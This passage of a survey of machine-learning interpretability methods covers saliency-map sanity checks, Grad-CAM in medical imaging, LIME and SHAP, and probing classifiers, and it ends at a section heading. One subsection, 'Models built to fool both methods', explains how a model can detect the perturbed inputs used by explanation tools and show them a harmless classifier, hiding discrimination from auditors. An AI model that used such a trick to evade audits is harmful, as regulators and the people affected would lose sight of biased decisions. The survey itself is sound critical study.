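By 2018 users had many saliency methods to choose from and little basis for choosing except how the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

The model test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and redraws the map at each stage. By the end, none of the learned weights remain, so a map that explained the network's learned behavior should look very different from the original.

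The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't show how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. A map that stayed the same would not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

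They ran the model test on Inception v3, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They ran the label test only on the small networks.

| Method | What happened to the maps in the model test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | They changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | They changed | Passed |
| Integrated gradients | The signs were scrambled, but the object stayed visible | Mixed |
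| Guided backpropagation | They barely changed | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | They barely changed | Failed |

The mixed result comes from multiplying by the input. If you multiply a picture of a bird by random noise, you can still see a bird. After the top layers were randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients maps fell to about zero, but only when the calculation included the signs of the values. Many heatmaps ignore the signs, so a person looking at one could easily mistake a randomized network's explanation for a working network's.

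Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp transitions without a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation. They traced the effect in a toy network with one convolutional filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighboring units are active. That pattern changes at edges, so even a random filter traces outlines. Viewers can mistake these outlines for an explanation, because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

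A method can pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, a program that drew random dots, with the model's weights as the seed, would pass. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, such as debugging, and called the paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

They cited two papers that had already criticized these methods. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that some of the methods produce much the same picture whichever neuron they are meant to explain. In 2018, Nie and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. Criticism of guided backpropagation therefore began within about two years of the method's publication.

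### The objection that the tasks confound the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the tests were poor evidence against guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centered object, may have the same problem.

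In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld's correction is to compare maps across several tasks *t* that could have produced the same image:

- effect of the model = sum over tasks *t* of P(*t* given *x*) × (map from the network trained on *t* − map from a random network)

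The 2018 test is the special case with a single, natural task. Yona and Greenfeld designed other tests in which they knew the right answer. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, then trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. In a third, they joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each highlighted both pictures for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

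This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but it is less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph and an ordinary classifier. Perhaps the same map is correct for both the trained and random networks there, but then she can't use it to judge whether the network has learned anything. The evidence is also thin, mostly example maps judged by eye, for two methods and one of the two tests.

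Yona and Greenfeld accepted the principle behind the tests, that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on the model. But they concluded that the tests, even when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They suggested asking which method works better for a given task, much as Jacovi and Goldberg had for faithfulness in general.

### Libraries and official examples

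Software for saliency maps was available before the main critique of them appeared. Adebayo and colleagues, who published that critique in 2018, thanked a Google team for open-source implementations of the methods they tested, which included guided backpropagation. The best-known tutorials for general users came later. PyImageSearch, a site that teaches computer vision, published a Grad-CAM tutorial on March 9, 2020, and presented the method as a way to debug networks.

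The official example for Keras, a popular deep learning library, followed on April 26. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) adapts code from a 2017 textbook and was last modified in March 2021. It loads a trained network, draws a heatmap over an elephant, then draws separate heatmaps for the dog and the cat in a single photograph. It contains no caveat about what the heatmaps show. Leaving out the randomization tests is defensible, because Grad-CAM passed them. The lack of a warning about the color scale matters more in practice. The code divides each heatmap by its own highest value, so the hottest spot always gets the brightest color, however little it added to the score. A user who compares the dog's heatmap with the cat's can't tell which class had stronger evidence. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, made a stronger claim in the title of its own official example,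 *Grad-CAM Reveals the Why Behind Deep Learning Decisions*.

Captum is an interpretability library for PyTorch, a deep learning framework that many researchers use. *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021), a tutorial on PyTorch's official site, dates from November 30, three years after the randomization tests, and promises "an easy way to understand which features are contributing to a model's output".

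Captum still offers guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed the randomization tests. The 2026 version of Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explains how they work and recommends them for convolutional networks, but doesn't mention the tests. The warning in the Captum code for guided backpropagation is about how to set up the network's ReLU units. One of the further-reading links under guided backpropagation and deconvolution leads to Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper, with nothing to indicate that it is a critique.

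Captum also offers two measures of explanation quality, infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity is the gap between predicted and actual changes in the score. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An edge detector would probably do well on sensitivity, since small changes to a picture hardly affect its output. The 2024 survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* similarly observes that the methods that failed the randomization tests had performed very well on other metrics. Users who run only one check could easily choose one that a flawed method passes.

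### Chest X-rays

A misleading heatmap could do the most harm in medicine, which is also where researchers have compared heatmaps with experts most carefully. In October 2022 Saporta and colleagues published the benchmark CheXlocalize. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the team tested seven widely used saliency methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and compared the results with those of human experts.

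All seven methods located the conditions less accurately than radiologists did, whichever diagnostic model the team used. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, said in The Decoder's *Clinical AI* that saliency maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The team suspected that the heatmaps' coarseness was part of the problem. When a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells covers an X-ray of about 2000 by 2000 pixels, each cell is more than 140 pixels wide, and the smooth shape on the screen is mostly interpolation.

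In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) later used the Stanford X-rays on which radiologists had marked findings for comparison. They measured the hit rate, the share of findings for which a map's hottest point falls inside the outlined area. On 520 findings, radiologists who marked a single point scored 88.8%, while Grad-CAM scored 57.5% with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of the image.

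A low hit rate doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Like the highlighted words in text data sets, the outlines test plausibility, so a map that correctly showed the model relying on a shortcut, such as a hospital's marker on the film, would count as a miss. Either way the doctor has a problem, but the fault may lie with the model rather than the map.

Chapagai and colleagues therefore also asked whether a map can warn that a particular prediction is wrong, which is closer to clinical use. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the site and the network.

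For each decision, they computed the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest, divided by the chest's share of the image. A ratio of 1 means that the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. If sensible maps went with correct answers, the ratio should be higher for true findings than for false alarms. They scored how well it separated the two on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At the original hospital, the ratio scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. Each network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the cutoff, scored 0.646 and 0.660 respectively.

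Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector never improved it by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the relationship between heatmaps and errors had reversed. After accounting for confidence, heatmaps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi. The team also tried LIME and SHAP on smaller samples, but neither made the approach work.

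Grad-CAM passed the model randomization test on both networks. Randomizing the last layer's weights left almost no correlation with the original maps. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still no use for catching mistakes. In some networks, this is to be expected mathematically. If a network averages its last feature maps and adds up the weighted averages to get the class score, the class activation map is that score spread out over the image, so it can't provide an independent check on the score.

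The study's measure, whether the heat falls on the chest, is crude, and a radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung. Evidence on what doctors do with heatmaps is mixed. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations failed to offset the harm that a biased model did to clinicians' judgments. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy on 912 scans when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and read about 25% faster. But they read each scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so some of the gain may come from the second reading. How much is unknown, because no comparison group read the scans twice without heatmaps.

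Papers still present heatmaps as proof of what a model has learned. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* calls its Grad-CAM images "compelling evidence" that the model learned real signs of disease instead of artifacts. The same section reports that the images had an average overlap of 0.08 with the areas pathologists marked, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper attributes the mismatch to the known coarseness of Grad-CAM and keeps its conclusion.

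### What students learn

Christoph Molnar's online textbook treats the doubts about saliency maps much more fully than the 2020 survey he led. The chapter *Saliency Maps* gives formulas for plain gradients and Grad-CAM, explains saturation, and reports which methods passed or failed the randomization tests. It also shows the methods disagreeing. The network labeled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", but Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Molnar writes "We just do not know" about another set of conflicting maps.

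The chapter also mentions a criticism of the tests, though not Yona and Greenfeld's, which is about the tasks. It cites a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the metrics for evaluating saliency maps are inconsistent with one another. Molnar must therefore have written this passage in 2020 or later, so readers of earlier editions can't have seen it.

Another textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), devotes a section to the randomization tests and states that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "are essentially edge detectors". Adebayo and colleagues had drawn an analogy with edge detectors, and Yona and Greenfeld had since shown cases where the analogy fails. Fleck observed that claims become more certain as they move into textbooks, and this seems to apply to critiques as well.

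University slides vary more. In *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, a slide deck for Stanford's course CS230 in autumn 2025, Katanforoosh framed the lesson around a zoo that is reluctant to use an animal classifier because its staff don't understand how the classifier decides. The slides present saliency maps as a way to ease the zoo's concerns, then cover integrated gradients and class activation maps, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. They include no randomization test. Later, Katanforoosh writes that "Attention maps are the Transformer equivalent of saliency maps for CNNs" and that darker means "more influence". The slides cite Vig's paper on visualizing attention but none of the 2019 critiques. Katanforoosh may have added caveats aloud.

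The University of Washington's course CSE493G1 made doubts about saliency maps central to its lecture of June 4, 2026. The slides, *Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), list "the spirit of skepticism" among the things students should take away. They introduce plain gradients and Grad-CAM, and use Grad-CAM to show that a bird classifier relies on the background. They then turn to "the catch," which is that many saliency methods produce maps that look the same after the weights or the training data are randomized. The next slide distinguishes plausible from faithful explanations, and a later one applies the lesson to attention.

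The slides don't list the methods that passed or mention any criticism of the tests. Because the caveat comes right after Grad-CAM, a student could reasonably conclude that Grad-CAM failed, but it passed. The slides also date the 2018 paper to 2020, which makes it seem that the field noticed the problem later than it did.

Krishna and Kamath show students how to test what a heatmap suggests. In their example, Grad-CAM heatmaps had suggested that a network trained on ImageNet recognized cartons partly by the watermarks on the photographs. Li and colleagues then added watermarks to other pictures and checked whether the network's predictions changed.

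## LIME and SHAP feature scores

LIME and SHAP automate experiments like Li and colleagues' watermark test. They alter an input many times, record the model's output each time, and turn the results into a score for each part of the input. Unlike gradient-based methods, they work on models without gradients, such as random forests.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method has five steps:

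1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the input, each missing a random selection of parts.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets the width of the neighborhood.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which parts are present, using only a few parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

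In the earlier example, the classifier is 95% confident that the review "dreadful and boring" is negative if either adjective is present. If its confidence falls to 50% when both are removed, and all four versions of the text get equal weight, the best-fitting linear model gives each adjective a score of 0.225. If the full text instead gets a weight of 1, the versions missing one adjective get 0.5 each, and the version missing both gets 0.1, each adjective scores only 0.09. Both scores are correctly calculated, but they depend on how wide a neighborhood the user chooses, and many users will accept the default.

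*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes LIME as removing and restoring words "one by one". That procedure would give both adjectives a score of zero, since removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction. LIME gives them positive scores because some of the altered copies of the text it tests lack both.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

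They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so seeing the photographs a second time may explain some of the change, though probably not most of it.

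LIME can easily expose a classifier's reliance on snow, because snow fills its own patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint isn't in any particular patch. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the classifier's behavior is complicated even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit and showing it to users. In April 2019, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

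### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. Because this amount depends on the order, the rule averages over all possible orders. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated features as the players and the model's output as the payoff:

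- *v*(*S*) = the expected output when only the features in *S* are known
- score of feature *i* = the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*), where *S* contains the features that joined before *i*

In the review, whichever adjective is added first raises the confidence from 0.50 to 0.95, and the other has no further effect. Each adjective comes first in half of the orders, so each scores half of the 0.45 increase, or 0.225. The starting value and the two scores add up to the prediction (0.50 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.95).

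Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's linear model produces Shapley values if a copy with *k* of the *M* parts present gets this weight:

- weight = (*M* − 1) / (number of ways to choose *k* parts from *M* × *k* × (*M* − *k*))

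The weight is infinite for the full and empty inputs, so the linear model must match the original model's output exactly on both. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

The uniqueness proof for Shapley values makes SHAP less arbitrary than LIME in one respect. But the proof applies only after someone has defined *v*(*S*), the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. Most models can't run with features missing, so whoever defines *v*(*S*) must choose how to handle the missing ones.

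### Two ways to remove a feature

Software has to fill in the missing features somehow, and there are two main ways to do it:

- Conditional removal, also called observational, averages the output over cases that share the known values.
- Interventional removal keeps the known values and draws the others from the data without regard to them.

Suppose the model is *f* = *x*₁. A second feature, *x*₂, always equals *x*₁ in the data, and both are 1 or −1 with equal chance. The input is (1, 1).

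| Known features | *v* with conditional removal | *v* with interventional removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Conditional and interventional removal differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. With conditional removal, *x*₂ = 1 implies *x*₁ = 1, so the output is 1. With interventional removal, *x*₁ is still 1 or −1 with equal chance, so the average output is 0.

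If *x*₁ joins first, it gets all the credit with either kind of removal. If *x*₂ joins first, it gets all the credit with conditional removal and none with interventional removal. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2 with conditional removal, but gives *x*₁ a score of 1 and *x*₂ a score of 0 with interventional removal. If *x*₂ were an applicant's race and *x*₁ a neighborhood code that matched it perfectly, conditional removal would give race half the credit and interventional removal would give it none, though both results would be correct Shapley values.

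Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. To make the calculation practical, they offered the "optional" assumption that features are independent, which turns conditional removal into interventional removal. Kernel SHAP makes this assumption, so it returns scores of 1 and 0 in the example, although SHAP's definition gives 1/2 and 1/2.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares several such methods as proposed with what their code computes. Tree SHAP, a fast version for decision trees, originally estimated conditional averages from the training cases in each branch. But trees contain no information about features they never use, so Tree SHAP too would give *x*₂ a score of zero in this example. Methods by Aas and colleagues and by Frye and colleagues model the relationships between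 features, and would give each feature 1/2 if they estimated those relationships correctly. SHAP's tool for linear models can compute either version, so its scores depend on a setting.

### Objections to both forms of removal

Kumar and colleagues called the choice a "catch-22". With conditional removal, the scores depend on which features the user includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, *A* and *B*, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both are 1, each gets half the credit. If the user adds *C*, an exact copy of *B*, then *A* gets two thirds while *B* and *C* get one sixth each. The predictions are the same, but *A* now looks four times as important as *B*. If *B* were a sensitive attribute and *C* a proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results depending on whether they included *C*.

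Interventional removal makes the scores depend on inputs that never occur, such as *x*₁ = −1 with *x*₂ = 1. Changing the model from *f* = *x*₁ to *f* = 6*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ doesn't affect its output on real data, because *x*₁ always equals *x*₂. But it changes the interventional scores to 6 for *x*₁ and −5 for *x*₂, while the conditional scores stay at 1/2 each.

Some problems remain even when features are independent. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, they all get the same score, even if one is much larger than the others. A positive score can also mislead someone who wants to improve their result. Kumar and colleagues gave the example *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets a score of +2, which seems to suggest that a higher *x* would raise the output, but the output is already at its maximum.

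### When each form is right

Four months later, Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the two forms of removal answer different questions.

For rejected loan applicants, they recommended interventional removal, because applicants need to know what the bank's model uses. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by score, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature is set to its average.

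"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommended conditional removal for biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response, because they care about the disease rather than one particular model. Its experiment used gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 because they also credited correlated genes that the model had ignored. A model that spreads its weights over correlated genes could also share the credit, without conditional removal.

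Chen and colleagues also saw a benefit in scoring features that a model doesn't use. In a survey of 25,535 people, a model that predicted death within five years didn't use body mass index, but conditional removal gave it a nonzero score because it was correlated with features the model did use. They noted that the same effect could help an auditor detect a proxy for race, but that simpler correlation checks could too.

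Their advice addresses the objection that there are two kinds of Shapley value, but not the objections about multiplied features or about what people infer from a positive score.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional removal for almost all uses, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Aas and colleagues preferred conditional removal in risk management because impossible inputs can produce implausibly large scores. The 2026 paper recommends interventional removal for debugging and conditional removal for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in real data.

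Even specialists sometimes mix up the two camps. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) correctly explains the difference between interventional and conditional removal and computes both versions, but it lists Aas and Frye as supporters of interventional removal, although both had developed conditional methods.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for how changing one feature may change another. In the example, if *x*₂ causes *x*₁, each gets 1/2. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, *x*₁ gets all the credit, because setting *x*₂ would not change *x*₁. A method by Frye and colleagues counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If *x*₂ is the cause, this method gives it all the credit, even though the model never uses it. Both methods require causal knowledge that users may not be able to get from the data alone.

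### Models built to fool both methods

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could hide discrimination from a regulator by exploiting the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Its model combines a classifier that decides purely by race or sex, a harmless classifier that uses an unrelated feature, and a detector that recognizes altered inputs. The model uses the discriminatory classifier for real people and the harmless one for inputs the detector identifies as altered.

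Slack and colleagues tested the trick on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. When the harmless classifier used one unrelated feature, that feature replaced race at the top of LIME's ranking for every test case in the first two data sets, and replaced sex in 91% of cases in the third. Against SHAP, the trick displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. When the harmless classifier used two features, the trick worked against SHAP in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities. They attributed this drop to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the prediction, which spreads credit over several features.

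The model built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original discriminatory classifier in every test case, while the one built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases.

These results show that a regulator can't rely on LIME or SHAP scores to clear a company it suspects. They don't imply that ordinary explanations are usually wrong, because an honest developer has no reason to build such a model. Researchers are still working on defenses, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

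### Scores and "what if" questions

People often use SHAP to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores can be useless for this. If a model has only one feature, for example, the feature's SHAP score is the model's output minus its average output. Two models can therefore have the same score at a point where one model's output is rising and the other's is falling.

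The theorem covers models with many features and applies to any method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose a user tries to tell from the scores which of two behaviors a model has near an input. For sufficiently flexible models, including most neural networks, the theorem states:

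- sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed chances of recognizing each of the two behaviors. Guessing by coin flip also makes them add up to 1. This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not that a particular trained network is one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

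In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem undermines this kind of conclusion. They may have been right, but the scores alone couldn't establish it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommended changing the feature and running the model again. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculated how many runs it would take to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when the inputs change by 5%. With ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect it more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This is practical for many models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

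Later papers proved other limits. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs, a feature that appears in no minimal rule for the prediction can score higher than one that does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proof was verified with the proof checker Lean, shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every pair) at the same time. In the example, one training run might produce the model *f* = *x*₁ and the next *f* = *x*₂, so a faithful ranking would have to reverse between runs and would not be stable.

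### How data scientists read the plots

Correlated features confuse people as well. Kaur and colleagues planted flaws in their data, and one was almost the same as the worked example, with two columns that recorded the same information about education. Only 3 of the 11 data scientists raised any doubt about those columns. The team chose the flaws after interviewing six other data scientists about problems in their daily work.

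The team introduced another flaw by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. The plots showed a spike in predicted income at 38, but only four people questioned it. One participant, using the tool that plots the model directly, accepted the spike because "the explanation clearly shows it".

In the survey of 197 people, 97 saw doctored plots that showed the least important features as the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and considered the model just as ready for use. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately say what the scores for a single prediction represented, and more than half didn't understand them at all. SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the other tool. People with more machine learning experience read the plots better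 and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

These results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, in which explanations made students more suspicious, but the tasks were very different. A highlighted patch of snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, while a bar labeled "age" looks reasonable even when the ages are wrong. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Weerts and colleagues, who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

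### The SHAP library and its warnings

Lundberg and Lee posted an early version of their idea, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, in November 2016. The full paper followed in May 2017 with a link to the SHAP library. The software was available more than two years before Slack's attack and almost three years before the critique by Kumar and colleagues. But the 2017 paper already included the assumption that features are independent, so users who read it could have known about that limit.

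SHAP soon became popular. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) described the Shapley approach as one of the most popular of its kind, and *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) called SHAP one of the most used, especially in biology and medicine. Both descriptions are researchers' impressions rather than counts. Some people learned the idea from a textbook. For example, *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) cites Molnar's textbook for its explanation of Shapley values.

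One of the three pages in the *Topical Overviews* of SHAP's documentation is now a warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues. It cautions that SHAP shows which features are informative for a prediction, not which ones a decision maker should change to get a different outcome. The article was online by June 9, 2021, when *What I Read* (2021), a personal reading log, linked to it.

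That warning is about using a model to draw conclusions about the world. A user could follow it and still misread the model itself, for example by taking a score of zero for race as proof that no proxy for race affected the decision.

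## Probing classifiers

Feature attributions describe how parts of an input affected a prediction. With a probing classifier, or probe, researchers study what a model's activations contain. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a translation network represents the tense of a verb, although nobody programmed it to. She would take three steps:

1. Run the network on thousands of sentences labeled "past" or "present", and save each sentence's activations from one layer.
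2. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone, without changing the network.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the activations *h* by a grid of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

- probabilities = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Suppose a sentence's activations are (2, 1). If the trained weights are (1, −1) for "past" and (−1, 1) for "present", and the constants are zero, the scores are 1 and −1, and the probe gives "past" a probability of 0.88.

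If a probe trained to predict tense from a layer's activations does much better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes tense. Critics object that the probe may have learned the task largely on its own, and that even if the activations contain the information, the network may never use it.

### From thermometers to a toolkit

Researchers were already training linear classifiers on word vectors in 2015. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to the layers of image classifiers and gave probes their name. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, they trained probes to predict each photograph's class. The error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the pixels to 31% near the output. Alain and Bengio compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places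 without affecting it.

The error falls, even though a layer can lose information about the photograph but can't add any, because a probe measures how usable the information is rather than how much of it there is. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as rows of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person escape in time.

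They also found that the random layers of an untrained digit-recognition network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can perform well even when the network has learned nothing. They warned that a probe with too many inputs could overfit, which would make its measurements "entirely meaningless".

In *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues turned probing into a standard set of tests. They designed ten tasks for sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences. The tasks included predicting the length of a sentence, the tense of its main verb, and whether two neighboring words had been swapped. If the tense probe succeeds, they wrote, the network "is storing readable tense information".

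Conneau and colleagues made sure that no verb form they asked about appeared in both the training and test sentences, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing a list of verbs. But they also reported that in 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was the most common tense in the sentence. A classifier given only which words occurred, with no neural network behind it, scored 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A network can therefore do well on the tense task without identifying which verb is the main one.

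The tasks reached users through SentEval, a toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) had introduced that March to compare sentence vectors on practical jobs such as judging reviews. A user writes one or two short functions, and the toolkit trains the classifiers and reports the scores. Conneau and colleagues added their probing data in May and hoped it would become "a standard way" to study sentence vectors. The toolkit's fixed settings make results comparable, but they also let users avoid deciding how powerful a probe should be.

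### Control tasks

In September 2019, eighteen months after the toolkit appeared, Hewitt and Liang published *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They started from a common task, labeling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be labeled an adverb, for instance, and "the" a plural noun.

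No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined:

- selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, which gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Besides linear probes, they trained multilayer probes, which have at least one layer of hidden units between the activations and the prediction. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

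| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, didn't fix this. Dropout randomly switches off units during training. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped much more and barely reduced accuracy.

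The gap can be negative. When the task was to find the word each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the random version.

Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Several studies had found that probes label parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. They suggested that the first layer makes it easier to recognize the word itself, which helps a probe guess its part of speech. An untrained network scored 96.3%, so by accuracy alone ELMo's second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about grammar, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

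High accuracy on a control task shows that a probe could have achieved a good score by memorizing, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang offered selectivity as context for interpreting accuracy. They also replaced the comparison of a probe to a thermometer with one to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

### Information and effort

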